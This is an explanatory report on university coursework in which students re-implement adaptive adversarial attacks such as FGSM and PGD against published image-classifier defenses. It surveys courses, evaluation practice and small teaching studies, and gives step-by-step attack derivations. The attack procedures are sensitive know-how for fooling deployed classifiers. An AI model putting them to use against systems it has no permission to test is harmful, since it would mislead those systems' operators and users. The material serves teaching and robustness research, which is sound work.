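# Re-implementing Adaptive Attacks on Published Adversarial Defenses as a University Assignment

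## The assignment and the ideas it rests on

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck", usually with a confidence score. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on labeled pictures. Researchers have known since 2013 that an attacker can change a picture too slightly for people to notice and make such a network return a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers have published hundreds of defenses, which are classifiers meant to withstand these changes. Others have then broken many of them, often with tools that already existed when the defense was published. Some university courses in machine-learning security now assign breaking a published defense as homework.

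Students first write the two standard attacks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), and run them on an undefended classifier. They then take a defense from a published paper and try to reproduce its published robustness. Next, they use full knowledge of how the defense works to build an attack specifically for it, and explain why their figure differs from the published one. Researchers work in much the same way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe their attacks on thirteen defenses as worked cases. They looked for reasons each defense might fail, first in the paper and then in the source code, built an attack, revised it when it fell short, and noted what they had learned. They also ask readers to stop after each description of a defense and think about how they would attack it.

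### Adversarial examples

Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County show the usual illustration of an adversarial example. A classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. Someone computes a pattern of noise for this particular photograph and classifier, rather than choosing it at random, and adds it after multiplying it by 0.005. The classifier then labels the photograph "airliner" with 99% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise from −1 to 1, no pixel has changed by more than 0.005, a little over one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

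The altered pig is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, usually measured per pixel. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny color photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight brightness steps up or down.

Researchers acknowledge that this definition is narrow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) compare it with a broader one that covers any input crafted to fool a network, which they call correct but hard to formalize. The narrow definition covers only misclassified inputs within distance ε of a given picture. It is easy to formalize but incomplete, because a rotated photograph or a sticker on a road sign can fool a classifier and still fall outside it. Coursework uses the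 narrow definition anyway because a program can check whether an input meets it.

Attacks on learned spam filters go back to at least 2004. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of the gradient-based attacks that students write today. The paper dates from 2013 but was posted online in 2017. A gradient lists how fast the classifier's score would change if each input value rose a little. Biggio and colleagues used it to lower a malicious file's score step by step until the classifier labeled the file harmless. Their main target was software that detects malware in PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so they let the attacker only add keywords, and five to ten additions almost always got a file past the simplest detectors. They also altered an image of a handwritten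 3 so that a classifier read it as a 7.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name the same year in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered ordinary photographs imperceptibly until AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labeled every one of them "ostrich". In a test on handwritten digits, a network still got 51% right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none right after adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large. The examples also transferred between classifiers. Digits altered to fool one often fooled another, with error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

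*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes matter so much, using only a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who can shift every value by ε will shift it up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that every shift moves the sum in the same direction. With n inputs and weights of average size m, ignoring sign, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colors), so at ε = 8/255 the sum moves by about 96m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move it by about 2m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same method to work on them. FGSM applies this method using the network's gradient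 in place of the weights.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A claim of robustness means little without a description of the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the standard guide to testing defenses, calls for every paper that claims robustness to include a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In the pig example, the attacker might want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or specifically "airliner" (a targeted attack), might know everything about the classifier, and might be allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.005.

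A defense must state a threat model, and an attack must stay within it. Without one, the defense's claim either can't be disproved or can be disproved trivially by painting over the whole image. If a paper claims robustness to changes up to size ε under one measure of distance, a larger change, or a small one under a different measure, may reveal something useful about the system but doesn't break the defense. Students can exceed the limit by accident fairly easily, since a single bug that lets pixels change by more than ε can produce a high success rate that isn't evidence against the defense.

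Researchers call attacks white-box or black-box depending on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or works on a substitute model and hopes the examples transfer. Biggio and colleagues had already described both, calling them "perfect knowledge" and "limited knowledge". Their limited-knowledge attacker trained a substitute detector on 100 files and did only slightly worse than the perfect-knowledge attacker.

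The assignment grants white-box access because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cipher's key, but Carlini and colleagues want it to be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Drawing fresh random numbers for each picture meets these conditions. Adding the same random vector to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

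### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack at a stated budget. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, ranks defended classifiers by robust accuracy, which it measures with a fixed suite of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models ranked there at ε = 8/255. Their average clean accuracy is 87.49% and their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so it still mislabels about a quarter of the pictures under attack. It also gives up some clean accuracy, reaching 93.6% compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier.

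Measured robust accuracy can be higher than true robust accuracy but never lower. Write f for the classifier, x for a test picture and y for its right label. The picture counts toward the true robust accuracy only if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ within the budget. No attack tries every δ, because at 8/255 each of the picture's 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, which allows up to 17 to the power 3,072 candidate pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits. The attack searches for a while and returns one candidate, and the picture counts toward the measured robust accuracy if f classifies that candidate correctly. Every picture that f classifies correctly under all changes is therefore counted, but so are some that f would misclassify under a change the attack didn't find.

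If a classifier labels 80 of 100 test pictures correctly and an attack finds adversarial versions of 30 of those 80, the measured robust accuracy is 50%. Anyone can confirm the classifier's 30 new errors by running the altered pictures through it. The experimenter knows only that this attack didn't work on the other 50. If a second attack succeeds on 12 of those, the measured robust accuracy falls to 38%, and no later result can raise it.

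This happens to real models, including good ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier under several attacks at the same budget. The classifier scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Under most of the paper's black-box attacks, it scored between 64% and 86%. These are all honest measurements of the same network, and a paper could have reported any of the scores under attack as its robustness.

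The same group then published the *MNIST challenge* (2017), which invited others to attack a defended classifier of handwritten digits by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the group released the weights and opened a white-box leaderboard, its own FGSM entry reduced the model's accuracy to 96.36% and its PGD entry to 92.52%. Restarting PGD from fifty random points reduced it to 89.62%. Outsiders submitted stronger attacks for almost four years, and the most recent top entry, from August 2021, reduced accuracy to 88.00%. Most of the drop came early, and the best entries differ by hundredths of a point. This is decent evidence that the model's true worst-case accuracy isn't far below 88%, but it depends on how hard people searched and doesn't rule out a stronger attack that they missed.

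To measure ordinary test accuracy, an experimenter runs the classifier once over a fixed set of pictures it hasn't seen and counts the correct answers. Anyone else with the same model and pictures gets the same count. Using those pictures to represent all pictures introduces some sampling error, but it is only about 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 pictures and 90% accuracy, and more pictures reduce it further. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* shows that an adversarial evaluation changes one line of code. The normal program evaluates the model on `x_test`, and the adversarial one evaluates it on `A(x_test, model)`. A is an attack that somebody had to choose and write, and more test pictures don't improve it.

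Random trials can't replace the attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails one time in a billion will pass a million random trials with a probability of more than 99.9%, and an adversary is looking for that one failure. They describe robustness as a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, but running attacks can only show that particular ones fail. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness. In 2019, though, proofs mostly required networks designed for the purpose, guaranteed far less robustness than the best unproved defenses appeared to have, and covered only the specific pictures checked.

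Better attack suites help but don't close the gap. *RobustBench* warns that evaluation is error-prone and tends to overestimate robustness, and it invites outsiders to attack its entries with methods built for them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score may reflect a strong defense "or simply a weak attack". It proposes pooling many attacks and judging each against the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each picture, though this standard is only as good as the pool. It also criticizes reporting a single budget, because varying ε changed the AutoAttack ranking of nearly every defense.

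### Three kinds of defense, and attacks made for them

Carlini defines a defense in his slides as a network that is accurate on the test data and resists adversarial examples. Without the accuracy requirement, a classifier that labels every input "dog" would qualify, because no perturbation can change its output. Most published defenses belong to one of three kinds, though a few alter the network's internal arithmetic and don't fit any of them well.

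The most successful kind of defense is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model during training and trains it on the resulting examples. Mądry and colleagues describe this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change within the budget that most increases the model's loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried adversarial training in 2014 with FGSM as the inner attack, and their digit classifier's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples at large budgets, the networks had no robustness to PGD, because they had learned to handle only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces.

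Other defenders clean the input before it reaches the classifier. They may compress the picture as a JPEG, transform it at random, or recode each pixel coarsely, hoping that the carefully computed changes won't survive. One such scheme, thermometer encoding, replaces a brightness of 0.13 with two ones and eight zeros. It targets the cause identified by the weighted-sum explanation, since a small shift in brightness often leaves the code unchanged.

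The third kind detects adversarial examples and refuses to classify them. The tester also has to report how many clean images the detector rejects, because a detector could stop every adversarial example by rejecting all images.

Each of these defenses can stop an attack written before it existed, but that is little evidence that it can stop one written afterward. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it targets. An attacker facing a cleaning step looks for changes that survive the cleaning, and one facing a detector looks for a picture that fools the classifier and also passes the detector. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attacks to have very limited value. Existing attacks and their usual settings were developed against older defenses and may fail on a new one for trivial reasons. For instance, some defenses only spoil the gradients that FGSM and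 PGD follow, without removing the adversarial examples. A real attacker whose first attempt fails will also look at what went wrong.

Biggio and colleagues saw this in their PDF experiments. Their plain attack did badly against neural networks, which seemed much more robust than the other detectors. But the network's score was almost flat over wide regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. They added a second term to the attack that pulled the malicious file toward the keyword counts of known harmless ones, which gave the search a direction to move in. With that term, the attack no longer stalled against the same networks.

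Defenders have largely accepted that they should test against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses, almost all of which had been evaluated with adaptive attacks, and broke all thirteen with stronger ones. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defense, without adapting it again to the new one.

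## What courses assign and what is known of the results

Courses in adversarial machine learning vary in how close they bring students to breaking a published defense. In some, students attack only undefended classifiers. In others, the target has a hidden defense, and in a few, students attack a defense whose workings they know. The courses described here all have public web pages, so they aren't a representative sample and don't show how common each kind of assignment is. Many universities keep assignment texts behind a login, and a syllabus that lists "defenses" as a topic may not show whether students try to break one.

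### Attacks on undefended models

The simplest assignment is to write an attack and run it on an ordinary classifier. *Hands-On Adversarial AI* (Tirmazi and Tirmazi, 2025) provides free materials for this, developed from student notes from a graduate course at the City College of New York. Students need Python, basic calculus and some probability, but no machine learning. They start with hash functions, which turn data of any length into short codes, and look for two inputs that produce the same code. This gets them used to building inputs that make a program fail. They then build an image classifier and fool it with the FGSM and PGD attacks.

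The University of Idaho's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) covered many more topics. In four homework assignments and a project, students implemented attacks and defenses on datasets of a few thousand images. The course spent about two weeks of lectures on adversarial examples and another two on defenses against them. Much of the remaining time went to poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), privacy, and applications such as malware detection. The lecture *Defenses against Evasion Attacks* (2024) explained gradient masking, which can make a defense look stronger than it is. However, the syllabus did not require students to write an attack designed for a particular defense.

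Heydari and Nyarko (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Undergraduate Cybersecurity Education*, describe a course designed for Morgan State University that nobody had yet taught when the paper was published. Its students work mostly with network traffic and malware rather than photographs. In the seventh week they run FGSM and PGD and experiment with adversarial training. As part of the final project they hand in a "robustness protocol", which lists the attack settings, the defenses they will test and how they will report the results. The protocol counts for only 2% of the grade, but it's a good idea, because a student who has committed to a hundred PGD steps can't quietly run ten to make the defense look better. It can only set a minimum, though, because when an adaptive attack fails, the attacker has to find out why and change the attack in ways that nobody can specify in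 advance.

National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW10 Adversarial Attack* (2021) turned the same attacks into a contest. Students received 200 CIFAR-10 pictures, 20 from each class, and could change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps. They uploaded the altered pictures to a server, which ran a hidden classifier on them and returned its accuracy. The attack was therefore black-box, and students built it using substitute models from a public library.

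The staff set four accuracy thresholds and gave a hint for each. FGSM, for which students received sample code, was supposed to lower the hidden classifier's accuracy to 65%. Iterative FGSM, a close relative of PGD that takes many small steps, was supposed to lower it to 38%. Students had to attack several substitute models at once to reach 18%, since a change that fools all of them is more likely to exploit something they share with the target. The hint for the last threshold, 5%, was the same attack plus "some techniques or luck", which in practice meant trying different sets of substitute models.

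The assignment is good practice in writing attacks that transfer, and students can see right away whether a change to their code helped. But the thresholds reflect what the staff thought each attack could achieve, not how well students did. Students can also reach them without asking why a defense works or where it might fail, because the assignment doesn't include a defense.

### Targets with a hidden defense

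Two years later, the staff made the target harder. National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW10 Adversarial Attack* (2023) warned students that the hidden target might combine several models and include "some passive defenses", meaning measures such as image compression that leave the network unchanged. The staff also raised the thresholds, which made them nominally easier to meet, and suggested more elaborate attacks.

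| Level | 2021 threshold | 2021 hint | 2023 threshold | 2023 hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 65% | FGSM | 70% | FGSM |
| Medium | 38% | Iterative FGSM | 50% | Iterative FGSM on a few substitute models |
| Strong | 18% | Several substitute models at once | 25% | Iterative FGSM with momentum on many models |
| Boss | 5% | Several models, chosen by trial and error | 10% | The same, plus random resizing and padding |

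The new hints address overfitting to the substitute model. An attack that takes many small steps can find changes that exploit quirks of that model's weights and don't work on any other model. Momentum carries part of each step's direction into the next, so the attack is less likely to get stuck. Random resizing and padding alter the picture slightly at each step, so the attack has to find changes that still work after small alterations. The difference between the two sets of thresholds doesn't measure how much the defenses helped, because the targets and the suggested attacks changed too.

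The 2023 homework also included a short exercise on JPEG compression as a defense. Students attacked one picture of a dog with FGSM, compressed the result and checked whether the classifier's label was still wrong. They then answered a multiple-choice question about why compression "can defend the adversarial attack". The attack isn't adaptive, so a correct label after compression is very weak evidence for the defense. A teacher could fix this by adding a question that asks students to change the attack so that it survives compression.

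National Taiwan University's *Homework 1* (2024), from a different course, came closer to an attack on a defense. Students altered 500 pictures from the hundred-class CIFAR-100 collection, again by up to eight brightness steps. The instructors called the task "gray-box". They told students that the target would be five models from a particular public repository, which preprocessing defenses might protect, but not which models or defenses. Half the marks depended on the target's accuracy and half on a report of up to four pages, graded for novelty, clarity and completeness of evaluation. The instructors suggested that students describe their own experiments, including tests against popular defenses.

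A careful student would therefore list likely defenses, build copies of them and look for changes that survive them all. An adaptive attacker does much the same, but the student has to guess what the defense is. Guessing also makes failure hard to interpret. If the target still classifies most of the pictures correctly, the defense may have removed the changes, or the changes may not have transferred from the student's substitute models. With full access to the target, a student could find out which by switching the defense off and running the same attack again.

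The follow-up, National Taiwan University's *Homework 2* (2024), dropped the defenses and made the attacker's goal harder. Students had to make an ensemble of five named models label all 500 pictures "apple", using changes of at most 4/255. For most of the performance marks, they also had to find a single pattern, with a larger budget of 12/255, that would fool another model when added to any of 200 pictures. Both tasks are demanding, but they test skill in optimization rather than in finding out why a defense appears to work.

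### Defenses that students know

Innopolis University's *Security and Interpretability of Machine Learning* comes closest to the assignment that this report describes. Students build a model in the first homework and keep it for the rest of the course. In the next they attack it with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and then defend it with adversarial training. After that they have to "attack and defend the model with adapted attacks", choosing one of three methods:

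- Adversarial retraining, in this version, trains a detector to tell adversarial pictures from clean ones.
- Kernel density estimation compares the network's internal description of a picture with its descriptions of training pictures from the same class, and flags pictures that lie far from the rest.
- Dropout randomization switches off random parts of the network on each run and flags pictures for which the output varies unusually much between runs.

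All three defenses are real research proposals, and Carlini and Wagner got past all of them in a 2017 paper on ten detection methods. They are good for teaching because they are short enough to implement in a homework, each requires a different change to the attack, and students who get stuck can look up a published solution. The drawback is that students can also look up the solution without attempting the problem.

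One weakness is that a successful attack may reveal a flaw in the defense itself or only a mistake in the student's implementation, because students attack their own version on their own model. Researchers face the same doubt whenever they reimplement somebody else's defense. Students can partly resolve it by first checking that their version roughly matches the published accuracy under the published attack.

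TU Berlin offers a more open project in which participants re-implement current attacks and defenses, evaluate them and design improvements. They may work on computer vision or large language models, and the stated aim is to reproduce results "where possible". This is close to real research, including the chance that a result cannot be reproduced. It is also harder to plan and grade than a fixed homework assignment, since one group might pick a defense with clean code and an obvious flaw while another spends weeks getting the original program to run.

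One goal of CS91R, a seminar taught at Swarthmore College in fall 2026, is for students to reproduce a classical attack and "evaluate a documented defense". The attack may be an adversarial example or one of several others, such as poisoning or copying a model through its answers. Students discussed the papers by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Mądry and colleagues on September 8, started a lab on attacks at test time the next day and had until the following Tuesday to finish it. A week is enough to write FGSM and PGD and run them on a defense, but it leaves little time to find out why an attack failed and build a better one. The final project suits that work better because students have seven weeks between the proposal and the paper, a period that includes a literature review, two checkpoints and a peer review of the draft.

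Some of the seminar's rules would suit any version of the assignment. For every paper, students note the threat model, the assumptions and one thing they would test, which is a natural start to planning an attack. They may attack only systems they own or have written permission to test, and the labs use models and data the course provides. Attacking a copy of a published defense on a course computer fits this rule much better than attacking a live service. Students may use AI assistants to study, but they must disclose this and be able to explain every line of code they submit.

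Other courses teach the reasoning through reading and lectures. Battista Biggio, whose early attack on PDF malware detectors is described in the previous section, teaches *Machine Learning Security* (2024) at the University of Cagliari. Four of the eleven papers for the course's reading group are about testing defenses: the paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on obfuscated gradients, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, a re-evaluation of defenses that adapt while they classify, and a method for finding adaptive attacks automatically. The schedule also included a guest lecture on certified defenses, which come with a mathematical guarantee. A student who reads these papers will know a lot about how evaluations go wrong, but may not be able to spot the same mistakes in unfamiliar code.

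*Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a set of slides for a course called Trustworthy AI, presents the argument in a form teachers could easily turn into an exercise. It starts with a naive defense, adding random noise to the training pictures, which fails because the attacker picks the worst change rather than a random one. The second defense generates adversarial examples once, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. This fails too, because the attacker can compute new examples against the retrained model. The slides use the term "second player advantage" for this, since the defender must commit to a model before the attacker moves. Students could build both defenses in an afternoon and break them with the PGD code they already have.

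### Google's self-study course

The largest set of exercises made for this purpose is Google's *Self-study course in evaluating adversarial robustness*, which Nicholas Carlini and Alex Kurakin published in 2020. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reused the exercises to test AI agents, the course contains 24 implementations of defenses from the research literature, rewritten by the course's creators to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. The paper compares the exercises to capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver exploits a planted flaw to find a hidden piece of text. In the course, the solver exploits a flaw in a defense that researchers proposed, by finding adversarial examples that the defense fails to stop.

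To test agents, Carlini and colleagues divided the work on each defense into four steps, which they say mirror what a person would do. These steps also give a fair idea of what a student faces:

1. Get the defended model to run, so that a picture goes in and a probability for each class comes out.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable, so that gradients can flow back from the output to the pixels. This is often the hardest step, because many defenses process the picture or the output in ways that block gradients.
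3. Run FGSM, mainly to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend FGSM into an attack with many steps and measure how many pictures the model still classifies correctly.

Simple code lets students spend their time on the defense itself. In research code, the few relevant lines may be buried among a thousand others, and an old program may depend on software that no longer installs. A teacher with two weeks for the assignment can reasonably choose simple code so that students have more time to work on gradients.

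The simplification also removes work that a real evaluation requires. Whoever rewrites a defense in fifty clear lines has already decided which parts matter, which is a large part of analyzing it. A student can also usually assume that somebody knows how to break an assigned defense, while a researcher can't assume that about a new one. The difference in difficulty also appears in tests of AI agents. The agent that did best on the rewritten defenses in early 2025 broke 75% of them but only about 13% of those in ordinary research code. A sensible course could use a few of the rewritten defenses for practice and then move on to one in its original code.

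### Work that students have published

Student theses show what one motivated person with a supervisor can do. *Adversarial robustness and attacks in Deep Learning* (Kuzmenko, 2022), a coursework paper at the National University of Kyiv-Mohyla Academy, covers robustness theory and attacks such as FGSM and Carlini–Wagner. Kuzmenko's slides, *Adversarial robustness and attacks*, add attacks that need only the model's outputs and list several defenses. These include TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly weighs clean accuracy against robustness, and hedge defense, which alters the input again before classifying it.

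In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a thesis at TU Wien, Jabary (2025) attacked classifiers by overlaying pictures with geometric masks inspired by hCAPTCHA, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The masks fooled classifiers about as often as existing techniques and took much less computation. Jabary argues that the usual requirement that changes be imperceptible doesn't describe real threats well. The thesis also tests a possible defense, which combines predictions from several layers inside a network to make it more robust. A defense from a student thesis needs the same adaptive testing as one from a well-known laboratory, and could make a good target for the next class.

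Neither work shows much about what a whole class would learn, because thesis students chose the subject, had months to work on it and met regularly with a supervisor.

### What studies of learning have measured

Two small recent studies look at teaching in this area. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, tested two capture-the-flag challenges on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. They recruited "security or CTF enthusiasts" through posters and a department message board and paid each of them $50 for an hour. Eleven were master's students. About 93% had played capture-the-flag before, but only two had a background in artificial intelligence, and only one had learned anything about adversarial machine learning from earlier challenges.

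Students had 15 minutes for each challenge. In the easier one, they trained a small text classifier by typing in sentences until it was at least 80% confident on six test cases. This taught them how a model learns from its users, but it wasn't an attack. Twelve of the 15 students solved it. In the harder one, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would stop recognizing orders for a particular cookie. Nobody solved it, though 53% said the time was sufficient.

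Students rated their agreement with four statements before and after the challenges. Afterward, more thought capture-the-flag was a good way to learn about subjects such as machine learning, and more rejected the claim that machine learning and security are unrelated. Their interest in machine learning didn't change, and they became slightly less enthusiastic about capture-the-flag as a way to learn security. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that the format engages students' interest in these threats. That may be right, but the students were already enthusiasts, there was no comparison group, and nobody tested what they knew. The clearest result is probably that 15 minutes is far too short for a beginner's first real attack on a machine learning system.

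*DARE-AI* (Khakurel and Rawat, 2025) describes eight labs at Howard University that combine AI and cybersecurity. In the lab on adversarial images, students change one randomly chosen pixel in a photograph of a Chihuahua, then a quarter of the pixels, then all of them, and an undefended classifier labels each version. With a quarter of the pixels changed, it labels the dog a French bulldog. The lab shows that changing pixels can mislead a network, but students do not compute which changes would do the most damage, which is what makes an attack adversarial. Random noise is a far weaker test, as the digit experiment by Szegedy and colleagues showed.

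After the labs, students filled in a 20-question survey. They rated their confidence in the subject at 2.5 out of 5 before the labs and 4.5 after. Khakurel and Rawat report that this difference is statistically significant (t = −5.48, p = 0.00039). Those values imply about ten respondents, which fits the other percentages in the results, all multiples of ten. All the respondents would recommend the labs, but only 20% said the part of the course with the adversarial lab had helped their grades most.

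The students gave both confidence ratings at the end, so the "before" rating relies on memory. This can help, since beginners often don't realize how much they have yet to learn, but students who have just finished a course they liked may also remember knowing less than they did. The students also estimated their own grade improvements. Confidence is an especially poor measure of skill in this subject, because many of the defenses that were later broken came from researchers who were confident in their own tests.

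Neither study measures what students learn from breaking a published defense, and no other study seems to. The arguments for the assignment are that it resembles what researchers do and the general view that people learn security by attacking things. Both are reasonable grounds for trying it, but neither shows whether students would learn more from two weeks of attacking a defense than from two weeks of reading about broken ones.

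Better evidence wouldn't be very hard to collect. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), a study of an AI tutor in general cybersecurity teaching, recorded which challenges students completed over a semester and their conversations with the tutor. At least one student consulted the tutor on 383 of the 396 challenges. Such records show what students did, and a course on breaking defenses could keep them just as easily, because a program can check every submitted picture.

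A useful study could give students an unfamiliar defense at the start of the course and another of similar difficulty at the end, and record how far each student's attack lowers the defense's accuracy within the budget. A second group could spend the same number of hours reading and discussing evaluation papers. The final test should also include a defense that has held up against strong attacks, and students should say which of the two defenses they believe is robust and why. Otherwise a student who has learned only to assume that every defense breaks would do as well as one who can judge whether a defense survived because it is robust or because the attack was weak.

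## Writing FGSM and PGD and checking that they work

Students can't tell from the accuracy figure alone whether an attack failed because the classifier is robust or because the attack code is faulty, so they need versions of FGSM and PGD that they can trust before they run them on a defense. Each attack takes only a few lines of code, but experienced researchers have got them wrong. DEEPSEC, a platform presented at a major security conference in 2019, re-implemented many attacks and defenses so that others could compare them. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of its attacks and one of its defenses and found a significant flaw in each. DEEPSEC's FGSM fooled a digit classifier on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version fooled the same classifier on 66%.

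### FGSM: one step

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier is about a picture. Training lowers it, and an attack raises it. Write L(x) for the loss on picture x with its right label, and g for the gradient, which has one entry for each of the n pixel values. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Each δᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ|. The best change is therefore ε times the sign of the gradient:

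x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Biggio's lecture slides, *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples* (2022), give the same derivation.

The size of each gradient entry doesn't affect the step because the budget limits every pixel separately. Even a pixel that matters little can change by the full ε without reducing how much the others can change. If the budget limited the total distance instead, the attacker would have to use more of it on the pixels that matter most, and the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

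Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and labels the picture "dog" if the score is above zero. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, changing one pixel value by ε moves the score by 0.000314. The sign step makes all 3,072 changes lower the score, so it falls by about 0.96. A picture of a dog with a score of 0.5 drops to −0.46, and an ε of just over 4/255 would have been enough to change its label. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel. The standard deviation of the total is then only √3,072, or about 55, times a single change, which comes to 0.017. Random noise would have to land almost 29 standard deviations from its average to change the label.

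This classifier is also a good first test of a student's code because the right answer is known in advance. The score should fall by 0.96, or slightly less if some pixels are too close to black or white to move the whole way. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a similar model, logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. For such a model, the sign step is exactly the worst change within the budget. Their classifier told 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

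In a neural network, the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear regions, within which the network behaves exactly like a weighted sum. It also found that the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions, and concluded that this refutes the assumption behind the weighted-sum explanation of adversarial examples. FGSM can still work, since it only has to raise the loss enough to change the label, but the result is a good reason to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

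### PGD: many small steps

PGD repeats the sign step with a smaller step size, α, and returns to the allowed budget each time. For one picture x, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it works like this:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Call this picture z.
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the loss for the right label. If the classifier gets z wrong, save z.
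3. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to z.
4. Replace z with z + α · sign(g).
5. Project z onto the budget: raise any pixel value below x − ε to x − ε, and lower any value above x + ε to x + ε.
6. Clip z to valid pixels: raise any value below 0 to 0, and lower any value above 1 to 1.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until z has taken T steps, then check the final z as in step 2.
8. Start again from step 1 with new random numbers, for R starts in total. The attack succeeds if it saved at least one picture.

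Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255. It may move between 0.469 and 0.531. If it is at 0.527 and the gradient is positive, step 4 takes it to 0.535 and step 5 brings it back to 0.531. A pixel that starts at 0.990 could rise to 1.021 under the budget alone, but step 6 stops it at 1.

Saving successful pictures in step 2 is easy to forget. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that PGD in the four most popular Python attack libraries returned the last picture it reached, even when that picture didn't fool the classifier and an earlier one had. On one defense with very noisy gradients, this mistake discarded successful attacks on 23% of the test pictures.

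### Choosing the settings

The step size and the number of steps have to be chosen together. A pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range needs 2ε/α steps to reach the other end. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255 for CIFAR-10, so crossing the range takes eight steps. They trained with seven steps and ran their hardest test with twenty. For handwritten digits they used ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01, so crossing the range takes 60 steps. Their standard attack took only 40, which may partly explain why 100 steps worked better. The table shows their digit classifier's accuracy under PGD.

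| Steps | 1 random start | 20 random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Too few steps can make a defense with no robustness look fairly good. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defense that combined several networks. Its accuracy was 48% in the original test, which used ten steps of PGD, and 0% with 100 steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 usually need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps with a step size of one brightness level. They also point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

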